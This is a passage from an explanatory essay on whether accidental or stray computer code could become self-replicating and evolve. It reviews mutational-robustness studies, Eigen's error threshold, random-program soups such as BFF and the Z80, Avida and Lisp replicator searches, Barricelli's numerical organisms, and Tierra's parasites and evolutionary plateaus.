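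Ordinary software tolerates random changes better than Ray expected. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs. They changed only code that the programs' tests ran, and they counted a program as intact only if it still passed every test. On average, 36.8 percent of single changes left the program intact, and no program scored below 21.2 percent.

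Weak tests that missed the damage explain part of this result. On average, 43.7 percent passed for everyday programs, whose tests ran less than half of the code, and 26.7 percent, which is still a lot, passed for four small sorting programs whose tests ran all of it. The researchers also examined 35 surviving versions of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, and ten had changes to internal values that made no difference to the result. When the test required only that the program compile and run without crashing, 84.8 percent passed.

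That last figure helps to interpret the finding in Langdon and Petke's *Software is Not Fragile* that when a C, C++ or CUDA program still compiles after a single change, it runs without error up to 89 percent of the time. Running without error is a much easier test than giving the right answer.

Harrand and colleagues tried to repeat the 2012 result in Java. They produced 180,207 altered programs, of which 98,225 compiled and 23,445 also passed all the tests. They reported that 23.9 percent of the programs that compiled passed, and found this similar to the earlier figures. But Schulte and colleagues had counted programs that didn't compile as failures, and by that measure the Java figure is 13 percent. Better tests don't seem to explain the difference, because the number of tests that ran a piece of Java code had almost no effect on how well it tolerated change. Java's stricter rules about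 data types may be part of the reason.

So the strong form of the brittleness argument, that almost any change is fatal, is wrong. Working programs seem to have many working neighbours. Ray is still right, though, that working programs are extremely rare overall. A program of 10,000 instructions, each 32 bits long, is one of about 2^320,000 possibilities, a number with more than 96,000 digits, and nobody supposes that more than a tiny fraction of them do anything useful.

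The changes made in the experiments were also less likely to break a program than accidental ones. The experiments moved whole statements or instructions that made sense somewhere, while a hardware fault flips a single bit. Schulte's dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, tested the same four sorting programs in several forms. The programs survived 35.2 percent of changes in assembly language, a readable version of machine code, but only 15.8 percent as executable files. The executable files contained fixed addresses that nobody had corrected after the change, whereas software tools recalculate the addresses when they convert assembly language into an executable file. Stray code in a network would be in executable form, so the lower figure is the better guide, though it is probably still too high.

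Damage from random changes also accumulates if nothing removes the broken versions. In the dissertation's experiment on a sorting program, only about 6 percent of versions two to four random changes away from the original still worked. The share that worked fell by close to the same factor with each change. If a quarter of programs survive each change, a sixteenth survive two, and about one in a million survive ten. But when Schulte and colleagues started from a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions and discarded broken versions after every change, they still had working programs after 250 successive changes. Among replicating programs, selection would remove the broken versions, since a version that cannot copy itself leaves no copies.

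Changes that leave a program working can make improvements easier to find, even if they improve nothing themselves. Renzullo, Forrest and Moses (2017), in *Neutral Networks Enable Distributed Search in Evolution*, generated 200 working variants of a small dictionary program called look. Some of them also repaired a fault in the original, in several different ways, and the repairs lay in separate clusters. A population that spreads out through harmless changes can reach repairs that are more than one change away from the original program. Schulte and colleagues had earlier planted faults in 11 programs and made 5,000 working variants of each. For eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired the fault, although the researchers had not selected for it. In both experiments, however, people supplied the tests used to decide which variants to keep.

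Some recent projects avoid random changes because they waste so much effort. *Satori-SWE* (2025) applies evolution to software repairs, but uses a language model to propose the changes because random ones often break the grammar or refer to variables that don't exist. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) recommends deliberate "mutations" in the software of internet-connected machines, with models that use the published technical standards to keep the altered programs' messages valid. Using models this way could make it much more practical to evolve software, but it provides little evidence about accidental changes because the model makes each change fit.

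### Eigen's error threshold

Even a tolerant program can change too fast. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a genetic molecule must be copied to persist despite copying errors, and his result applies equally to programs.

The variant that left 1.1 copies, and needed 91 percent of them to be exact, was a special case of his rule. In general, a replicator has L symbols, leaves s copies for every copy that its competitors leave, and has a chance u of an error in each symbol. The share of exact copies, Q, is then (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Putting this into the condition that s × Q must be greater than 1, and taking logarithms, gives Eigen's threshold:

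u < ln(s) / L

With a twofold advantage, s is 2 and ln(s) is about 0.693.

| Length L | Highest error rate per symbol | Roughly one error in |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.0087 | 115 symbols |
| 100,000 | 0.000007 | 144,000 symbols |

The permitted error rate depends much less on the advantage, s, than on the program's length. Raising s from 2 to 4 only doubles the permitted rate, while making the program a thousand times longer cuts it to a thousandth.

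The formula counts every error as harmful, so the permitted error rate is higher when some errors do no harm. If a third are harmless, only the other two thirds count, and the permitted rate rises by half. This tolerance cannot make up for a large increase in length.

Ray's first organism in Tierra was 80 instructions long, and he generally set the copying error rate at one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. This rate is between about a ninth and a twentieth of the limit for a twofold advantage. Between 3 and 8 percent of copies contained a change, so most offspring were intact but selection still had a steady supply of variants to act on. Ray found that much higher rates killed the whole population.

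He had to add these errors on purpose because computers copy so accurately. If one byte in a trillion were miscopied without being detected, a program of 100,000 bytes would be altered about once in ten million copies, and most altered copies would be broken or behave exactly as before. Checksums on network messages filter out still more variation.

Accurate copying lets a stray replicator persist as a long program without evolving any machinery to protect itself from errors, which early genetic molecules could not do. But it also produces very few variants for selection to work on. Variants can come from sources other than flipped bits. In Tierra, programs that copied inaccurately also moved pieces of code from one organism to another.

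## Whether replicators arise from random code

Tierra started from a replicator that Ray had written. To test whether copying can begin by accident, researchers can instead fill a memory with random bytes and let them run on one another as programs. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments of this kind in several programming languages and reports that replicators appeared in most of them. Nobody had written those replicators, so they arose by accident. It is less clear that they arose because programs had combined.

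### A soup of random programs

Most of the experiments used BFF, a version of a deliberately minimal language called Brainfuck. A BFF program is 64 bytes long. A byte can have 256 values, of which ten are instructions, and the computer skips all the others. The instructions work with two pointers, called heads, each of which can stand on any byte in memory:

- four instructions move one of the heads a step left or right;
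- two add 1 to the byte under the first head, or subtract 1 from it;
- two copy the byte under one head to the place under the other;
- two brackets mark a loop, which repeats until the byte under the first head is zero.

A random program contains 2.5 instructions on average, so most random programs do next to nothing. The experiment runs like this:

1. Fill the soup with 131,072 random programs.
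2. Pick programs in random pairs and join each pair end to end, which gives 128 bytes.
3. Run the joined program from its first byte until it ends or has read 8,192 characters.
4. Cut it in half and return both halves to the soup.
5. Change about 0.024 percent of the bytes at random, and go back to step 2.

Each round is called an epoch. Instructions and data occupy the same bytes, so a program can rewrite itself or its partner while it runs. The set-up has no step that scores or copies programs, but the experimenters do arrange the meetings by joining two programs for the length of one run. Any bytes that cross from one half to the other during the run count as an exchange.

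The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, because thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 percent of 1,000 runs.

One replicator from these runs depends on a loop of only five instructions. The loop moves the writing head one step back, copies a byte, moves the reading head one step forward and repeats. The copy comes out in reverse order, but it still works because the program's working parts read the same in both directions.

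The researchers traced one takeover by giving each of the soup's 8.4 million bytes a label that was copied along with it. The first replicator appeared at epoch 2,355, but it could not handle zero bytes. A period of "zero-poisoning" followed, and then a different family of replicators took over. The first replicator to appear is therefore not necessarily the one that takes over the soup.

### What the first controls showed

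To check whether some soups contained a replicator from the start, the researchers ran 1,000 fresh soups for only 128 epochs, long enough for an existing replicator to spread. Replicators took over in three of them. Even a working replicator can fail to spread, because it comes second in half of its pairs, and the program in front may destroy it. When the researchers planted one hand-written replicator in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 percent of runs.

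Random mutation did not seem to be responsible either, since takeovers were about as common without it. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, so that no new randomness entered the soup, the takeover rate rose to roughly 50 percent. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

That reading was reasonable, but all of these controls counted only takeovers, so they missed any replicator that appeared and died out. They therefore could not distinguish what creates replicators from what spreads them.

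### Other languages, and one that failed

Forth, a language in which instructions pass values through a stack, produced replicators much faster than BFF. Replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all runs. The researchers' version of Forth made this easy because it has a single-byte instruction that copies itself into the first byte of the partner program. Replicators that copied whole programs soon evolved from this one-byte replicator.

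The researchers also tried the instructions of real processors. They placed random 16-byte programs for the Z80, a 1970s chip, on a grid and ran neighbouring programs together in a simulated processor. The first replicators used the stack, which in this set-up began at the far end of the partner's memory, so pushing a value wrote it into the partner. Replicators that used the Z80's block-copying instructions usually displaced them later.

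Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, found the same order of events among 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes. The early type filled the entire program with a long chain of paired "load" and "push" instructions, each pair writing two bytes into the partner. The later type used LDIR, a single instruction that copies a whole block, and needed only a few bytes. Programs met partners more often if they solved an arithmetic problem, but the LDIR type also took over, more slowly, when the researchers removed that reward.

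A chain that fills 32 bytes probably doesn't have to arise by chance all at once. On the related Intel 8080 processor, the replicators were just two bytes, 01 and C5, repeated. 01 loads the two bytes that follow it into the processor, and C5 pushes them into memory, so even a short stretch of the pattern writes more of the pattern. In a Forth soup with one long memory instead of separate programs, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw crude replicators of this kind fill their neighbourhood within seconds. Replicators that could fill the whole memory took about a minute, or 180 billion instructions.

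The exception was SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is not positive. With enough memory, SUBLEQ can carry out any computation, including self-replication. The shortest replicator the researchers wrote in it took 60 bytes, and they then designed a variant of the language that allowed one of 25 bytes. In both versions, a planted replicator often took over quickly, but random soups stayed random through billions of executions. Replicators can therefore spread easily in a soup where they are very unlikely to arise.

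### The 2026 re-analysis

Knierim, Versari and colleagues, a group that includes two of the original authors, re-examined BFF in July 2026 (*BFF*). They used a detector that tests programs one at a time. It joins a program to random bytes and runs the pair, then joins whatever is now in the second half to fresh random bytes and runs that, continuing for five generations. It does this in nine separate lines of descent and counts how many of the 64 byte positions still agree. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 do, though the exact threshold made little difference.

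With this detector the researchers could time the first appearance. In an ordinary soup it took about 2.5 million interactions on average. Since each interaction changes two programs, that makes 5 million programs tested. They then dropped the interactions altogether and generated programs at random, with four different recipes for choosing each byte:

- *Uniform*: all 256 values are equally likely.
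- *Soup mix*: values are as common as among the bytes that an ordinary soup writes shortly before a takeover.
- *Half instructions*: a coin toss decides whether the byte is an instruction.
- *Half instructions plus 64*: as above, but the value 64 counts as an instruction, because it helps the two heads to start at the same place in the two programs.

They also tested slower change, in which each byte of an existing program had a small chance of being replaced each round. The table gives the average number of programs tested before the first replicator appeared. For the ordinary soup, the average was 5 million.

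| Share of bytes replaced each round | Uniform | Soup mix | Half instructions | Half instructions plus 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 million | 1.7 million | 450,000 | 94,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 million | 10 million | 2.1 million | 520,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 million | 19 million | 4.1 million | 990,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 950 million | 35 million | 7.9 million | 1.9 million |

Pairing did about six times better than uniform sampling but worse than every other recipe in the top row. Knierim and colleagues describe the best recipe as roughly 25 times more efficient than the soup. That figure fits a count of interactions, since 2.5 million divided by 94,000 is about 27. Their other comparisons count programs tested, and by that measure the factor is about 53.

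The lower rows are a fairer comparison, because an interaction changes only one or two bytes in a hundred, whereas sampling replaces them all. At that rate of change, uniform mutation needed 40 to 90 times as many programs as pairing. Even mutation with the soup's own mix of bytes needed two to four times as many. Random change needed fewer programs than pairing only with the two recipes that a person had chosen, and nobody would choose the recipe in an accident.

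So pairing helps the search, and a good part of the help seems to come from the mix of bytes it creates. Simply drawing new programs from that mix worked 17 times better than drawing them uniformly. Stray code in a real computer also has a rich mix, without a soup, because it comes from working programs and is already full of instructions. Knierim and colleagues conclude that pairing in BFF is "not an unusually powerful search operator". They still believe that recombination in biology is powerful, but they doubt that pairing in BFF is a good model of it.

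The 2026 results also help explain the 2024 control. If one random program in 29 million is a replicator, only about one in 220 soups of 131,072 programs contains a replicator at the start. If 22 percent of those replicators spread, about one soup in 1,000 should have an early takeover, and the 2024 experiment found three. Early takeovers were rare because each soup began with few programs, so their rarity doesn't show whether random sampling is a good way to find replicators. The agreement is only rough, since the 2026 figures come mainly from a dialect of BFF with a single copying instruction that also moves the reading head. Other dialects gave very similar results.

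A second experiment tested whether replicators have to be built up from smaller pieces. The researchers defined a merger as the copying of neighbouring bytes that no program had copied together before. Mergers of earlier mergers form a family tree, and the researchers cancelled any interaction that would have exceeded a set limit on the tree's depth or on the number of ancestors brought together. Replicators still appeared with a limit as low as 2, but somewhat later. When the researchers banned copying altogether, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1, a replicator still appeared in 40 percent of runs within 50 million epochs.

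The limits did prevent replicators from taking over the soup. This was to be expected when copying was banned, because replicators spread by copying. The looser limits probably also made it harder for them to spread, since a replicator that has picked up a changed byte makes a new merger when it copies that byte along with its neighbours. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how replicators originate than about how they spread.

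The evidence is mixed on whether pieces of code can combine without a designer. Random programs exchange material, and replicators emerge from the exchange, but they also emerge without it. Interaction explains the spread of replicators better than their origin, because a replicator needs something to overwrite to spread but can first arise by chance.

### How much luck

Odds of one in 29 million correspond to about 25 bits, or roughly the chance of a coin coming up heads 25 times in a row. A byte is 8 bits, so finding a BFF replicator is about as hard as guessing three bytes exactly. The shortest copying routine in the 2026 dialect takes four bytes, but it can appear in many places in the program, and most of the bytes around it don't matter.

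Each additional byte that must be exact makes a replicator 256 times less likely to appear by chance. A replicator that needed 20 particular bytes in particular places would appear in about one in 256^20 random programs, or one in 10^48. If a billion computers each tested a billion random programs a second, they would need about 5 × 10^22 years to find it, which is more than three trillion times the age of the universe. By the same arithmetic, the 25-byte replicator in the SUBLEQ variant would appear in about one in 10^60 programs, so billions of executions would have almost no chance of finding it.

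Such figures can understate the chance of finding a replicator, because they give the odds of one particular replicator and there may be many others. In Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, programs are strings of instructions from a set of 26, and researchers usually start with a replicator written by hand. According to *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015), Avida's designers assumed that replicators were too rare to find by chance. There are about 1.7 × 10^21 programs of 15 instructions, so a search for one specific ancestor of that length would take a thousand processors 50,000 years, at a million programs a second each. But when Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested a billion random programs of that length, they found 58 different replicators.

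### A complete census, and a search in Lisp

For shorter Avida programs, replicators can be counted rather than estimated. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every possible program of eight instructions, almost 209 billion of them, and found exactly 914 replicators, or one in 228 million. There were none among the 8 billion programs of seven instructions, and earlier searches had found none of five or six. Every program ran alone, so none of these replicators arose through interaction between programs.

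All 914 replicators contain the same three instructions, which reserve memory for an offspring, copy one instruction into it, and split it off as a new program. Almost three quarters belong to four clusters, within which a chain of single changes leads from one replicator to another. The replicators fall into two families with different copying methods, and every chain of single changes between the families passes through a program that cannot reproduce. At this length, the replicator that happens to arise first therefore limits what its descendants can become, at least until they grow longer.

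The researchers also put ten copies of each of the 914 replicators into one population and repeated the contest 200 times. The descendants of three of them won 131 of the contests. Most of the 914 never won, so even among programs that can copy themselves, few are likely to take over a soup.

John Koza and James Rice had looked for replicators two decades earlier in a different kind of language, Lisp, whose programs are nested expressions. For *Process for problem solving using spontaneously emergent self-replicating and self-improving entities*, a patent they applied for in 1992, they chose functions that would run in any combination. In the first version, one function found a matching program in the population and copied all of it. Replicators were so common, and grew so fast, that they used up the computer's memory almost at once.

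Koza and Rice next split that function in two, one to find a program and one to copy it. About one random program in 38,339 now replicated and met extra conditions, such as having a working function for absorbing other programs. Under stricter conditions, only one program qualified in a search of 350,000. They filled the starting pool of the next run with 3,000 artificial programs modelled on the replicators that the search had found, so that run did not start from purely random code either.

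| Random programs | Replicators | Bits of luck |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp, some extra conditions | one in 38,339 | 15 |
| Lisp, stricter conditions | one in 350,000 | 18 |
| Avida, 15 instructions | one in 17 million | 24 |
| BFF, 64 uniform bytes | one in 29 million | 25 |
| Avida, 8 instructions | one in 228 million | 28 |

These numbers depend as much on the languages as on chance, because the designer of a soup decides how much of reproduction to build into the language, and chance has to supply the rest. In Lisp, one function copied an entire program. Avida has ready-made instructions for reserving memory and splitting off an offspring. BFF can copy only one byte at a time, but it lets a program write directly into its neighbour. Adami and LaBar point out that if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in", replicators would be trivial to find.

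### Where interaction did help

The best evidence that combination can help the first replicators arise comes from Amoeba, which Andrew Pargellis modelled on Tierra but started from random instructions. The only count of how often replicators arose in its first version is second-hand. Tyler's mailing-list post *Modelling of abiogenesis* quotes a summary in which replicating strings of code appeared in 3 percent of cases.

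In *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World*, Pargellis (2000) chose a set of 32 instructions for a later version so that a random program would need nine essential ones to replicate. To his surprise, colonies formed whose members had only seven. They could replicate with fewer because they shared instruction pointers, which mark the instruction a processor will execute next. When a pointer ran on from one program into its neighbour, the neighbour's code carried out part of the replication.

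If each essential instruction has to be exactly right, a program that needs seven instead of nine is 32 × 32, or 1,024, times as common. It also needs suitable neighbours, which reduces the gain. Still, interaction clearly allowed programs that could not reproduce alone to reproduce, and nobody had planned it.

Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, described the steps that led to the first replicators in Amoeba. Some instructions became more common than others, then short blocks of instructions spread through memory, and finally some of these blocks joined to form replicators. The first step resembles the enriched mix of bytes in BFF. The last step involves joining, whereas BFF replicators were found to need no build-up of merged pieces. The two results don't contradict each other, because one system may take a route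 that another doesn't need, but they do mean that results from BFF alone shouldn't be generalised.

### Computing is not enough

In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved that not every system able to compute anything can support replicators. Their proof concerns cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow fixed local rules, like the Game of Life.

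They asked whether an automaton could contain a limited pattern that changes over time and produces any number of copies that behave in the same way. They then built one that cannot. It is a single row of cells with small computing units that move along it. Together with the cells they write on, the units can carry out any computation. But each unit puts an arrow in every cell as it leaves, and a unit that enters a cell marked by another halts immediately. Units that come close to each other also halt. Each unit can compute in its own part of the row, but units cannot pass information to one another, and no pattern can multiply without that.

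The proof places replication strictly between two levels of computing power. Every automaton that can imitate all other automata of its dimension can also support replicators that compute. Every automaton that supports such replicators can run any computation, but some automata that can run any computation support no replicators. The proof concerns whether replicators can exist, not whether they will arise. In SUBLEQ, they exist but have never arisen from random code.

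### What a soup provides and a working computer does not

The automaton's marked territories closely resemble memory protection, which modern operating systems use to keep programs in separate regions of memory. The comparison is limited because an operating system also copies files and starts programs on request, and computer viruses reproduce by making those requests. Still, the comparison points to the main difference between the soups and working computers.

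In a soup, every string of bytes runs. BFF skips bytes it does not recognise. The Z80 experiments wrapped memory addresses round so that a random program could not access memory outside its pair, and they limited the number of steps to end infinite loops. Whatever a program did, it returned to the soup and could run again. On an ordinary computer, a random program will usually attempt something illegal within a few instructions, and the operating system then ends it and reclaims its memory. Most stray bytes never run, because they sit in memory as data and the processor is never directed to execute them.

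In a soup, any program can also overwrite another. BFF and the Z80 soups put the partner's memory next to the program's own, and Amoeba, as Greenbaum and Pargellis note, had no write protection. The home computers that once used the Z80 had no memory protection either, so a stray program could in principle have copied itself across the whole memory. But they normally ran one program at a time, and when it went wrong, the owner restarted the machine.

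Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, objects to the soups as models of the origin of life for a different reason, which is that running the code takes machinery far too complex to expect in lifeless chemistry. For instance, finding the bracket that matches another bracket is nearly impossible for a simple molecule, though it is easy for a computer. This objection matters little for stray code, because computers already have that machinery in enormous quantity.

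Stray code on a protected machine lacks the access it needs to reproduce. It would have to request memory or a network connection from the operating system, send a copy of itself, and get something at the other end to run it. Each request must follow an exact format, and a few requests together soon take more than 20 exact bytes. The obvious way around this is a fault that has software already built to copy do all the copying, as in the ARPANET collapse, where two lost bits were enough to cause the failure.

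## What replicating programs gain when they combine

In the BFF soups, programs became replicators without a long build-up of merged pieces. Combination could still matter later, once replicators exist and selection can keep the mixtures that reproduce best. Several experiments start with programs or numbers that can already copy themselves, in closed systems where a bad change rarely causes a crash.

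### Barricelli's numbers

According to George Dyson in *Barricelli's Universe*, the mathematical biologist Nils Aall Barricelli filled the five-kilobyte memory of the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with random numbers on the evening of 3 March 1953. He had generated the numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck.

Barricelli was testing a theory that genes were once independent organisms that united by symbiosis. He thought that mutation and selection alone could not explain how evolution started, because a very simple replicator has too few workable variants. The ARPANET ring, for example, had only 64 sequence numbers to try. Replicators that unite can vary far more. If a single number can take 36 values, a group of five has about 60 million possible forms, though most of them will not reproduce.

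His organisms were numbers in a row of 512 cells, with values from −18 to 18, as Rhizome explains in a note on an essay by Alexander Galloway. In each generation the computer worked out a new row from the old one:

- A number n puts a copy of itself n cells to the right of its own position, or to the left if n is negative.
- If the old row had a number m in that cell, n puts another copy m cells from its own position, and so on until it reaches a cell that was empty or that it has already used.

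A 1 by itself just moves one cell to the right in every generation, and a −1 moves one cell to the left. Neither ever becomes two. Side by side, they multiply:

| Generation | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | · | · | 1 | −1 | · | · |
| 1 | · | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | · |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the first step, the 1 moves right into the cell where the −1 was, so it also leaves a copy one cell to the left of its starting place. The −1 does the same in the opposite direction, and one pair becomes two. Other rules, which Barricelli called norms, determined what happened when different numbers reached the same cell, and these collisions produced the mutations. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Nils Barricelli* credits the compact version of the copying rule, written as a short program, to Barricelli's collaborator Alex Bell.

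Barricelli called a group of numbers that reproduced together a symbioorganism. Taylor, Dorin and Korb's *Digital Genesis* lists his observations, which include groups that formed spontaneously, parasites, and the crossing of material between two groups. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nils A. Barricelli* reports that dominant species stayed the same for many generations and then suddenly gave way to others. Ashford, Sakallioglu and colleagues' *Symbiogenesis* (2026) replicated his core findings and extended his row of cells to two dimensions.

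The 1 and the −1 combine by interaction, since they remain separate numbers, while crossing between groups is exchange. The pair gains a property that affects reproduction, which is the kind the stray-code argument requires. But Barricelli's rule guaranteed this gain, because a number can make a second copy only with another number's help. His experiments are good evidence about what happens when replicators need partners, but much weaker evidence that replicators generally need them. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he wrote that his symbioorganisms "are not living", but argued that living things are one type of symbioorganism and that the whole class can evolve in similar ways.

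### Parasites in Tierra

Ray's Tierra, the system with the forgiving 32-instruction language, did not require programs to cooperate. Its 80-instruction ancestor could copy itself alone:

1. It searches memory for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of that length.
3. It searches for the pattern that marks its copying routine, and the routine copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
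4. It splits off the copy, which gets a processor of its own.

Some 375 of these programs filled a soup of about 60,000 instructions. A routine called the reaper then made room by killing programs that were old or had caused many errors, but it left their code in memory. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other but let them read and run each other's code.

Ray traced the origin of one parasite to a single flipped bit. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. If a particular bit flips in instruction 42, the first pattern turns into the second, so the program finds its "end" too early and measures itself as 45 instructions long. It then copies only those 45, so its offspring lack the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. In a crowded soup, they search the surrounding memory for the missing routine, find a neighbour's, and run that.

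Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. They were shorter than their hosts and therefore quicker to copy, but they could not replace them, because a parasite with no host within reach leaves no offspring. The two populations rose and fell in cycles. Over about a billion instructions, a series of further types followed:

| Length | How it reproduces |
|---|---|
| 79 | Copies itself, and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
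| 51 | Uses a host's copying routine, and can get round that resistance |
| 80, with 19 changes | Copies itself, and makes a parasite's processor copy it too |
| 61 | Reproduces only next to programs like itself |
| 27 | Sits between the 61s and captures their processors |

When a parasite's processor runs the third type's code, that code overwrites the parasite's record of its own location and size. The processor then copies the third type instead of the parasite. Parasites died out where this type spread.

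The programs in the table interacted without having to merge, and Ray had not written any of these relationships into the system. At first, selection favoured only faster copying, but once these relationships appeared, a program's success depended on its neighbours. In one test, Ray started with 20 sizes of self-copying program and turned mutation off. After 30 million instructions, 8 sizes were left. When he added one type of parasite to the same mixture, 16 were left, counting the parasite.

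Ray also split the ancestor by hand into two overlapping programs of 46 and 64 instructions. Neither could replicate alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. This was the closest match to Barricelli's idea, but Ray did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved in Tierra without his help.

Tierra's most famous product, a self-copying program of 22 instructions, owes less to combination. It evolved from a longer ancestor under conditions that favored shorter programs, and it was not a parasite. It needed 146 processor steps to reproduce, while the ancestor needed 839. Another run, 15 billion instructions long, produced a program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished. Human programmers also use this technique, called loop unrolling. These programs are good evidence that selection improves what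 reproduces, at least up to a point.

### Change with mutation turned off

At one point Ray switched off the random errors, but the programs kept changing. He reported that once a community was complex enough, parasites that copied sloppily moved pieces of code between programs and rearranged them on a large scale. The mechanism "has not been worked out", he wrote, though he suspected that parasites did not distinguish living code from dead or half-copied code.

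The journalist Kevin Kelly gives a more definite explanation in *Out of Control*. In his account, the reaper kills a host while a parasite is using its copying routine, and a new program is born in the same space. The parasite's processor continues with a mix of the remaining old code and the new code, so the offspring is a mixture. Ray told Kelly that this "amounts to sex with the dead". The explanation is consistent with how Tierra leaves dead code in memory, but Ray's more cautious version is safer because he was describing his own system.

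Either way, this is the best example in any of these systems of code exchange that nobody designed. Ray wrote the ancestor but no routine for swapping code. Exchange may also explain the 51-instruction parasite in the table. It differs from the 45-instruction one by a single event in which seven instructions "of unknown origin" replaced one, and a flipped bit can change an instruction but cannot add six more.

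An ordinary computer offers much less opportunity for this, because of memory protection and because the operating system normally clears a block of memory before giving it to another program.

### Building and exchanging functions in Avida

Tierra's programs became better at reproducing and at exploiting one another, but they did not evolve any other abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested whether programs could evolve a more complicated ability in Avida, where each program has private memory and so cannot use its neighbour's code.

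Their ancestor could only copy itself. Programs received extra processor time if they read two numbers and returned the result of a logical operation on them. The hardest of the nine operations, EQU, gives a 1 wherever the two inputs agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Avida's only logical instruction is NAND, which gives a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else, so a program must combine at least five NANDs to compute EQU. The reward doubled a program's speed for the easiest operations and multiplied it by 32 for EQU.

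EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50, where the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations. No particular simpler operation was essential, but some had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. A few of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they first appeared and became useful only in combination with later ones.

EQU is a new property built from simpler parts, but those parts came together by mutation alone, within one line of descent. The programs did not join, interact or exchange code, so selection can build something complex without combination in any of those three senses. The requirement that is harder to meet is a series of smaller steps that each bring some advantage, which the researchers provided here. In a wild population of stray code, a program would gain nothing from performing half of a logical operation unless that happened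 to help it copy itself.

*Sexual Reproduction Reshapes the Genetic Architecture of Digital Organisms* (Misevic, Ofria and Lenski, 2006) compared 200 Avida populations that evolved for more than 10,000 generations, some with sexual reproduction and some without. In the sexual populations, Avida paired new offspring and swapped a stretch of code between the two. The researchers then took ten programs from each population and tested every possible single change to them, along with a million versions with two changes, a million with three, and so on up to ten.

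The programs from sexual populations were more modular. The instructions for one operation sat closer together and overlapped less with those for another, and the effect of one change depended less on what other changes were present. John Holland's case for recombination depends on swapped pieces still working in their new programs. Apparently regular swapping can create that condition, since programs whose functions are scattered will more often have broken offspring. But the experiment measured how the programs were organised, so it doesn't establish that the sexual populations improved faster. Avida's designers also wrote the swapping procedure, which always exchanged corresponding stretches of code, whereas accidental exchange would be much less orderly.

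### The levelling-off objection

The most damaging objection to all these systems is that they stop evolving. Ray writes in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long period of rich adaptation, Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". The community of programs may have become more complex by then, but individual programs generally have not. Barricelli had a similar difficulty in the 1950s, when a single symbioorganism would take over the whole row of cells and nothing further happened.

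Ray compared four versions of Tierra's language, and all four reached a plateau after about 350 to 2,000 generations. He explained that a program of 20 to 60 instructions that copies itself quickly is very hard to beat in a uniform memory, because a more elaborate competitor takes longer to copy. Parasites also tended to disappear once the hosts had become compact, so the interactions responsible for most of Tierra's interesting evolution faded as the programs became efficient.

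One possible reply is that some of the plateaus were higher than they looked. In Ray's fourth language, different runs stopped at lengths between 23 and 43 instructions, as if the longer programs had got stuck. Ray found that the longer ones mostly used fewer processor steps per instruction copied, because they had unrolled their loops:

| Length | Steps per instruction copied | Steps to reproduce |
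|---|---|---|
| 82 (ancestor) | 8.39 | 688 |
| 24 | 3.96 | 95 |
| 43 | 3.33 | 143 |

So the 43-instruction program is more sophisticated, but the 24-instruction one still leaves more offspring if every program gets the same amount of processor time. Running the system for longer produced no significant further change in either case. This reply shows that evolution found more than one kind of solution, but not that it would have continued.

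Changing the reward doesn't settle the matter either. When Ray favoured large programs, one run produced some that were more than 23,000 instructions long, with no obvious limit. But a longer program isn't necessarily better adapted, and even with this reward, program length usually levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions.

Other researchers have tried to make the objection measurable. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard counted how many new components of a system persisted for longer than chance would explain. The total kept growing in the fossil record, but not in the two artificial systems they examined, one of which was modelled on Tierra. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his system, Geb, passed this test. In Geb, simulated animals with evolving neural networks fight and reproduce on a grid. This is a counterexample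 to the claim that no artificial system can keep producing novelties. However, a system can accumulate lasting novelties, which is what the test counts, without producing anything more complex.

The experiments may also have been too small and too short. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, Ray accepted that digital evolution had not yet run on an adequate scale, but also that computers might be a poorer medium for it than chemistry. He did not think a larger scale alone would solve the problem, and he favored a more varied environment, where a program would need to do something more complicated than copy itself quickly. He thought the internet could provide such an environment.

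### Network Tierra

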